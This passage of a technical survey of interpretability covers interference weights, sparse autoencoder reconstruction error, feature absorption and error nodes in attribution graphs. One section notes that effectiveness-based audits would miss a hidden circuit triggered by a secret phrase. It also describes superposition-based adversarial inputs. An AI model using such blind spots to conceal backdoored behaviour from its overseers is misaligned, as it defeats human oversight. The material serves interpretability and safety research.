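where $\mathbf{1}_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For "IN" and "utions", the second term is always zero. The first is negative for any positive weight, so this weight makes the prediction worse every time it is used. But it does so only slightly, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

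Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes a lot of computation to calculate for weights that do not lead straight to a logit. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and finding out which effect is larger can take a huge amount of text. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens, but estimated helpfulness only for random samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

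### Reading individual features

A feature's largest virtual weights sometimes match what it responds to. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which go to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters, are also helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the useful ones.

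The largest weights can suggest the wrong circuit. In one feature, which is active on line breaks in computer code, the strongest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text, but a second position signal, arriving through attention, almost exactly cancels them. An analyst who looked only at the largest weights might therefore wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. Its most effective direct inputs are negative weights from other kinds of white space, which stop it from responding to spaces and tabs, while attention detects that the text is the right kind of code. Looking at weights one at a time does not reveal the cancellation, however large or effective each weight is.

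Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly always helpful. Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights over the full range of effectiveness and found that the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. However, the distribution had no gap separating real weights from interference.

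### How much can be removed

Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the tokens.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
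| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. Most of the weights in the table are therefore dispensable, and effectiveness is a good guide to which ones. But even the 50 million weights left in the last row are about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the weights, which is roughly equal to that count, badly impaired performance.

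A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. The 47.6% calls for some caution because about half of the active weights would appear helpful if tiny weights helped or hurt purely by chance. But the helpful share was still in the tens of percent when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

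Most of those helpful weights do very little. By the paper's estimate, the best 2.4% of weights would provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would provide 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model. These estimates add up the effects of single weights, which only roughly predicts the effect of removing many together.

The harmful weights seem to reduce the model's performance only a little. In the sample, their total harm was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful weights. Interference is therefore more of a problem for someone trying to interpret the model than for the model's performance.

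Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference would not be enough to make this model readable, and they suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose that 1,000 tokens can end a word and that each of them makes 1,000 word-starting tokens more likely. Connecting these tokens directly takes a million weights, all of which may be helpful. Connecting them through a single feature for "a word has just ended" takes 2,000. Some transcoder features are also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. Better units might reveal a much smaller set of connections, but nobody has found such units for this model. It is therefore unclear how much of the density comes from the choice of units and how much from computation that is complicated in any units.

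### Why analysts turned to single prompts

Circuit researchers at Anthropic moved to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, according to Olah and colleagues. These graphs trace how active features influence one another on a single prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is the virtual weight between them multiplied by the source feature's activation, so a connection from an inactive feature disappears however large its weight is. If 200 features out of 10 million are active, at most 40,000 of the 100 trillion possible connections remain.

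Counting only the weights between features that are active together removes a lot of interference. Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Interference between features that are active together remains, and an explanation of a particular output should include it because it contributed to that output.

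A graph for ACETYLCHOLINE shows how the model completed that word, but not what the same features do in other contexts. Averaging over many prompts gives a somewhat more general account, and expected attribution is essentially such an average. But a simple average over active features misses inhibition. If a negative weight keeps its target feature off, the two features are never active together, so the weight looks unused. Turner and colleagues therefore calculated what the target would have done without the weight, for weights leading into features.

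### Whether alignment research can ignore them

Olah and colleagues tentatively think that alignment research can ignore interference, and they suggest that understanding whole models may depend on whether they are right. The tiny transformer gives their view some support. Training made its strongest weights helpful and left the harmful ones much weaker, so any consistent pursuit of a goal would more likely depend on the helpful weights.

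That evidence comes from ordinary text, where interference stays small because few features are active and their effects partly cancel. An attacker can choose inputs for which these effects do not cancel. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how slightly activating many features that overlap with a target feature can produce a strong false signal. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each by 0.02 changes the target's readout by 1, as much as fully activating the target.

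Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small classifiers that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. From the overlaps between class directions, they calculated the most damaging small change to an input. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When attacks designed for one network were used on another, their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. They found similar patterns in image classifiers, mostly ones with an added narrow layer. Superposition is not the only cause of such attacks, and none of these experiments involved a language model. Still, a model whose useful circuits all serve the intended aims could misbehave on an input that exploits the interference.

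Analysts who use effectiveness and helpfulness to identify interference could miss a dangerous circuit, because both scores are averages over a sample of text. A circuit that responds only to a secret phrase would score zero on both if the phrase never occurred in the sample, however dangerous its effect. In the tiny transformer, about 16 million virtual weights had an effectiveness of zero. There is no reason to think that any of them belong to a hidden circuit, but the score could not reveal one, and an analyst who discarded every ineffective weight would also discard any such circuit.

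## What sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct

A transcoder estimated the features in the tiny transformer's table of virtual weights, and any such tool makes errors. Sparse autoencoders are useful for studying these errors because they only have to reconstruct one layer's activations. Researchers sometimes call the part that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Some of it is recovery error, and some may be activity that no small set of features could describe.

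### The training objective

An autoencoder's own units are its latents. With *n* of them, it computes a list of latent values $z$ from the activations $h$ and then rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i D_i.$$

$D_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises

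$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert D_i \rVert\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent in proportion to its value, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor $\lVert D_i \rVert$, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the values smaller and the direction vectors longer.

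Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest latent values. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets values below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

None of these objectives refers to the network's features, so analysts have to hope that only the right directions will give a reconstruction that is both sparse and accurate.

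The residual $e(h) = h - \hat h$ can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied public autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On the paper's task prompts, the share of variance they left unexplained ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

### What the residual can contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a model with three parts. If the autoencoder has learned only the features in a set $S$, then

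$$e(h) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin S} f_i w_i}_{\text{missed features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(h)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i w_i - \hat f_i \hat w_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

The missed features are probably mostly rare ones. A feature that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise adds only $p(1-p)$ to the variance, so a latent that represents a rare feature barely improves the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The most common feature could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all from the most frequent features, and the fourth,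 TopK, recovered 43%.

Dead latents, which never become active, make the shortage worse. The largest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live ones.

Dense structure is activity spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a simple case with one stable feature and random variation over many other directions, all at right angles to one another. Suppose the stable feature has the value 1 and the variation covers 100 directions with a typical size of 0.1 in each. The two parts then have the same average squared length. If the autoencoder sets every value below 0.3 to zero, it keeps the stable feature and leaves almost all of the variation in the residual.

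The penalty also causes shrinkage. For a single feature with value $f$ and a correct direction of length 1, the best latent value minimises $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

$$z = f - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

whenever this is positive, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a value of 1 comes back as 0.9, a value of 0.2 comes back as 0.1, and anything below 0.1 disappears. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders suffer less from this, but Engels and colleagues still found that the reconstructions from the public Gemma autoencoders were about 10% shorter than the original activations.

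A curved feature, such as the circle of months, leaves a different kind of error. If 12 latents point to evenly spaced positions on a circle and only the nearest one is active, the reconstruction misses about 2.3% of the squared length on average. With 24 latents it misses about 0.6%. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so curvature alone does not make it irreducible, but curved features do use up latents. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B in which autoencoders spread each curved feature over far more latents than it has dimensions.

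### Unexplained variance and dictionary width

If missed features were the only problem, a large enough dictionary would remove the residual. Measurements on Gemma 2 9B suggest otherwise. For autoencoders on layer 20 with about 60 active latents per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with a power law plus a constant. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

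$$U(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. Reaching 20% would take about 16 million latents, and no width would get below 18.6%.

The constant is extrapolated beyond the widths tested, so it depends on the trend continuing. It also describes one layer of one model at one level of sparsity, with one family of training methods. A better method might reduce the constant or eliminate it.

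Gao and colleagues had earlier found that adding a constant term improved their own fits, and suggested that activations might contain a noise-like component with little structure. They also trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise of the same dimension. On noise, the error scaled as dictionary width to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations, so doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on the activations. A noise-like component would therefore look almost constant over the widths researchers can test, which is consistent with the suggestion but does not prove it.

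### The predictable part of the residual

Engels and colleagues next asked whether the error has structure, using 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they fitted a linear map from the activation $h$ to the error vector $e(h)$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, where the $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. It was lower for autoencoders with more latents or more active latents. Shi and colleagues point out that these scores are averages over coordinates whose variances differ, so an $R^2$ of 0.5 does not mean the map accounts for half of the total error.

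Shrinkage alone does not explain this result. An error that is always a tenth of the activation would be easy to predict, but the predicted error would then point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

A linear probe could predict the squared length of the error even better, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Missed features would explain this. Suppose that the residual consists only of missed features at right angles to all the others, and that feature $i$ has the fixed value $s_i$ whenever it is active. The squared length of the residual is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missed features that are active. A probe along the direction

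$$a = \sum_{i \notin S} s_i w_i$$

returns exactly this sum, because $a \cdot h$ picks up $s_i^2$ from each of them. Real features have variable values and overlap somewhat, so the prediction becomes approximate.

Engels and colleagues then split each residual into a linearly predictable part and a remainder. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, and nearly all of the improvement came from the predictable part. In some other layers, the remainder shrank a little. They suggest that the predictable part is mostly missed features and dense structure, while the remainder is mostly error that the autoencoder introduces. The fitted constant is higher than the remainder, so some dense structure may stay in the residual however large the dictionary is.

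The evidence for this reading is mixed. To check it, Engels and colleagues fed an autoencoder its own reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and added controlled amounts of noise. Their estimate of dense structure correlated with the noise added to the input (0.98), and their estimate of introduced error correlated with the noise added to the output (0.90). But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. How well the method separates the two kinds of error therefore depends on how the features are arranged, which nobody knows for the real residual.

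The two parts also differ surprisingly little. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the remainder and 54% when trained on the predictable part. The latents of those trained on the remainder were about five percentage points less interpretable.

To test whether some errors come from an encoder that chooses the wrong latents, rather than from a poor dictionary, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a search for a better combination of the same number of latents. Total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the remainder hardly changed. Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly, so the errors do not come from random variation between training runs.

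### Whether the errors are worse than random ones

Two errors of the same size can affect a network's output very differently, depending on how sensitive the network is to their directions. In 2024, Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with sparse dictionary reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes the same size as the reconstruction errors. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to damage exactly what the model uses.

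Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Such a change is therefore mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model may not respond much to it. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of change.

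Against this baseline, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, the autoencoder errors did nearly the same damage as realistic random changes of the same size, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. Missed features would produce roughly this result, because an error made of real features lies in directions where real activations vary.

Another test on GPT-2 suggests that reconstructions keep most of what the model responds to. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's response rose most steeply. This happened at about step 41 for both real activations and their reconstructions, and at about step 52 for random ones. By a second measure, the model responded slightly later to reconstructions than to real activations, so the autoencoder had lost a little information.

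### Why the residual does not measure superposition

The residual measures how well an autoencoder rebuilds $h$, whereas the lower bound on total overlap between feature directions limits how well a linear readout can recover individual features from $h$. The fact that this bound is above zero is therefore not evidence that superposition causes the constant of 0.186.

In the example of two features in one dimension, $h = f_1 - f_2$ is only ever 1, −1 or 0. An autoencoder with one latent for positive values and one for negative values can therefore reconstruct $h$ perfectly, leaving no residual even though the two features overlap completely. In contrast, the dense variation over 100 perpendicular directions leaves a large residual but involves no superposition.

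The two results also depend on different quantities. The overlap bound depends on the number of features *d* and the layer's width *m*, which stay fixed when an analyst trains larger dictionaries and changes only the number of latents *n*. Shi and colleagues conclude that the bound does not imply that the constant exists or that it depends on $d/m$.

Superposition could still add to the residual indirectly if overlapping directions led the encoder to activate the wrong latents. A better encoder improved reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that this effect was minor in Gemma 2 9B, at least for the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues tested.

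### Absorption with two orthogonal features

An autoencoder can also misrepresent the features when its reconstruction leaves no residual. One such error is absorption, where a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents that feature instead. Shi and colleagues give a small example based on work by Chanin and colleagues.

Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "is the word *short*". Feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, both have the value 1 when active, and their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles. There is no superposition. Consider an autoencoder without biases whose two latents read along $u_1$ and $u_2$ and write along $D_1$ and $D_2$:

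$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \quad D_1 = w_1, \quad D_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1,$$

where $\delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. As $\delta$ grows, the "short" latent takes over more of the work of representing "starts with S".

| Active features | Latent values at $\delta = 0$ | Latent values at $\delta = 1$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
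| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| "Starts with S" only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

On the word "short", the latent values add up to $2 - \delta$, so a penalty on their sum is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent does not activate. If 8% of inputs are other words starting with S and 2% are "short", the average sum falls from 0.12 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.10 at $\delta = 1$.

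Templeton and colleagues' penalty also accounts for the length of $D_2$, but this doesn't prevent absorption. The penalty on "short" becomes $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. No autoencoder without biases can reconstruct this input exactly with a lower penalty, because the sum of the weighted latents cannot be less than the length of the vector they rebuild. Absorption therefore has the lowest penalty of any exact solution here, so better training would not fix it.

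Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", while a latent for the word "short" did. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, which confirms that this latent had absorbed that direction.

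In a broader survey, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary width and sparsity. That figure comes from a single spelling task and depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

Someone who explains a circuit with such a dictionary would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent "short" as starting with S. They could not detect this mistake from the residual or the unexplained variance.

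### Splitting and merging

Splitting happens when several latents share one feature, each covering some of the inputs. A larger dictionary may split a latent because the network makes finer distinctions, but the objective can also reward splitting when the network doesn't. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data generated from two features in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the combined objective than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalties.

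A dictionary with too few latents can make the opposite error and merge correlated features into one latent, which reduces its reconstruction error. A merged latent isn't always a mistake, however, because the network itself may store correlated features together, as the word autoencoder did with the months.

Both errors make the width curve harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues took latents from a large dictionary that were unlike any in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its squared error by about 10%. The smaller dictionary had clearly missed something, but many of the large dictionary's other latents were variations on latents the smaller one already had. The number of latents needed to reach a given residual therefore doesn't measure how many features the network has.

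### Variance as a guide to behaviour

On average, a larger residual raises the model's loss more. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the residual back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But an individual component can affect the loss much more or much less than its size suggests.

Some autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these generally have a large reconstruction error and a low KL divergence. Ordinary training can also use latents on variance that doesn't affect the output. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one trained on the output used two.

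The clearest example of a small component with a large effect is the swapping experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, published in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find the part of an activation that makes a model ready to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activation at one position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

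$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying this by the matrix that produces the token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, and combinations of them can produce any point in the activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined "J-space" as the points that can be written as a sum of a few of these vectors with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

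One experiment tested how the J-space component of a concept's vector and the remainder each influence the model's answers. The model was asked to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Each concept's vector was the model's activations on "Tell me about {concept}" minus the average for 100 other concepts, and its J-space component was the part built from 16 of the token vectors. The experiment swapped either this component or the remainder for that of another concept, with all changes scaled to the same size.

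| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New concept among the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 6 to 7% | 59% of trials |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% of trials |
| Remainder, with the J-space values held fixed | about 93% | 0% of trials |

Swapping the token vectors themselves worked in 88% of trials. The last row of the table suggests that the remainder had a slight effect only because later layers moved some of it back into J-space.

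The test favours J-space because the vectors were chosen for their effect on the model's output and the task was to produce a word. The remainder also affects the output. When a sentence required an adjective next, the model supplied one, although "adjective" was not among the concepts the method read from the activations. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, also distinguishes J-space from the "cognitive space" it is meant to approximate.

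A dictionary that captured only the remainder would explain about 93% of the variance in these concept vectors but lose almost everything the model uses to name the concept. Nobody has tested whether real autoencoders lose the component that carries this information.

### Dictionaries with random directions

A dictionary can also leave a small residual without containing the right directions. In another of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, all 3,200 features were equally common, so rarity could not explain a failure to recover them. BatchTopK, a widely used design, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model.

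On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. The first kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values. The second could move each direction only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept the encoder's directions fixed at random values. All three still learned their other parameters. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

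| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. In another test, a language model described each latent and used the description to predict when it would be active. The best restricted version across the designs scored 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for full training.

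Directions kept so close to their random starting points are extremely unlikely to match the network's features. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that any of the 73,728 latents could move far enough to match a given direction is below $10^{-315}$. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder instead learns to pick useful combinations from a large collection of random directions. With so many latents, some will also match a concept by chance.

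These results are a stronger argument against the scores than against the autoencoders. Fully trained autoencoders always explained significantly more variance, and they scored significantly better on probing and editing in about two thirds of comparisons. On the two other layers tested, one of them in Llama-3-8B, every version scored about 0.5 for editing, so that test could not have shown a difference. Shi and colleagues add that a more demanding test does show one. When Makelov and colleagues tried to control a known GPT-2 circuit by changing only a few latents, random directions did much worse than trained ones.

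Longer training may also help. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions were still near their starting points. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions from two training runs are barely more alike than random ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that the directions do eventually start to agree. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between runs kept improving for more than 1,000 passes, to an average similarity of 0.73. An analyst who stops training when the error levels off may therefore stop long before the directions are reproducible.

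## Error nodes in circuit graphs

Sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct part of each activation. Circuit researchers generally keep this part in the circuit as error nodes, because dropping it would make the rebuilt network behave differently from the real one. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so researchers then ask how much of the computation passes through them.

### Sparse feature circuits

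*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. It treats both the latents and the error $e(h)$ as steps in the network's computation, so each latent and each error vector is a node at every token position. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the activation variance.

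To find the nodes that matter for verb agreement, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scored the output by $M = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. Patching each node separately would take one run per node. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

$$\nabla_a M \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a$ is the node's value on each prompt. This estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the two values instead. They then dropped every node and edge whose estimated effect fell below a threshold.

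The test of the resulting circuit $C$ is a faithfulness score,

$$F = \frac{M(C) - M(\emptyset)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\emptyset)},$$

where $M(C)$ is the average score when everything outside the circuit takes its average value, and $M(\emptyset)$ is the score when everything does. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, whereas a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. That comparison flatters the latents, because one error node is a whole vector and one neuron is a single number.

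Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the errors. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many latents it contained. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage, probably because each attention or MLP output is only one addition to the stream. A poor reconstruction of that output leaves everything added earlier intact, while a poor reconstruction of the stream itself loses some of it.

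However, the errors alone were not enough for the task. Ablating a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place.

### What the errors contribute to verb agreement

A follow-up applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B, using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". A few prompts can dominate the average faithfulness score on this task. For example, if the full model scores 0.5 on a prompt, the empty circuit 0.4 and the circuit 1.4, then $F$ is 10. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts out of 50,538 on which the model confidently predicted the right verb. With this restriction, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

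At the last token of the prompt, the circuit contains a long chain of residual-stream error nodes leading to layer 18, where a latent for "plural subject" appears. The researchers suspected that the errors contain intermediate steps in computing this latent, which no single-layer autoencoder learns because they are spread over several layers. To test this, they set the last-token errors to their averages in all but the final two layers, which cut faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring only the "plural subject" latent to its original value was not enough to recover faithfulness, but restoring about 25 of the most important latents around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

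Much of the errors' effect on this task therefore comes from helping to produce a modest number of later latents. The experiment doesn't show whether they do this as intermediate steps or as ordinary features that the autoencoders missed.

Engels and colleagues found that only part of an autoencoder's error is linearly predictable from the activation. A commenter suggested that if the unpredictable part is the one that matters, the errors may carry no information about the sentence, and removing them might just give the next layer an input unlike any in its training. One of the researchers replied that patching in the errors from a prompt with the other kind of subject made the other verb form more likely, which errors without information about the prompt would not do. The commenter agreed that this made the objection much weaker, though both effects could be present. Repeating the restoration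 separately for the predictable and unpredictable parts would help to settle the question, but this test was only suggested.

### Why the graph always matches the model

The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* replace the MLPs with transcoders and cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights. The preferred tool is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output there and at every later layer:

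$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \leq \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, z_k,$$

where $z_k$ lists the feature values computed at layer $k$. With these reconstructions in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer research model still chose the same next token on about half the test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore run the original model on the prompt, record each true MLP output $y_\ell$, and add the missing part as a constant:

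$$y_\ell = \hat y_\ell + (y_\ell - \hat y_\ell).$$

The term in brackets is the error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their recorded values. They call the result the local replacement model, and it has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt.

It would have them with any transcoder, because the equation holds whatever $\hat y_\ell$ is. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, one transcoder multiplies the input by 1.4, and another always returns 0. An analyst sets the error nodes using an input of 5 and then changes the input to 10.

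| | Output at 5 | Output at 10, with the same error node |
|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 10 | 20 |
| Transcoder that multiplies by 1.4 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 14 + 3 = 17 |
| Transcoder that returns 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

Both transcoders match perfectly on the input 5 once their errors are added, although the second explains nothing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the errors are specific to the input, so the match holds only for that input. To find out how much the features explain, an analyst has to look at how much passes through the error nodes, or change something and see what happens.

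### From attributions to a readable graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the features influence one another linearly. An edge between two features equals the source's activation times the weight between them, which sums all the direct routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation function. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst tracing an answer backwards cannot go past one.

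Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $N_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, the total strength of all paths between every pair of nodes is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

The influence $r_s$ of a node is the strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by those tokens' probabilities. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

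Anything pruned from the graph counts as error. For a prompt whose answer is the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. Keeping 95% of the influence raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to read.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at input tokens,

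$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{input tokens}} r_s,$$

with the output probabilities scaled to add up to 1. The completeness score looks at single steps instead. It is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t r_t \big(1 - \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{errors}} N_{ts}\big)}{\sum_t r_t}.$$

Here $t$ runs over the features and the output tokens, and an output token's probability serves as its influence.

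Suppose a graph has one feature. The output gets 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from an input token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, so completeness is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/1.8, or about 0.76. Completeness is higher because it counts the full 80% that the output gets from the feature, even though some of the feature's own input comes from an error node.

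For the 18-layer model, *Circuit Tracing* compares a cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders. Each has 10 million features in total.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

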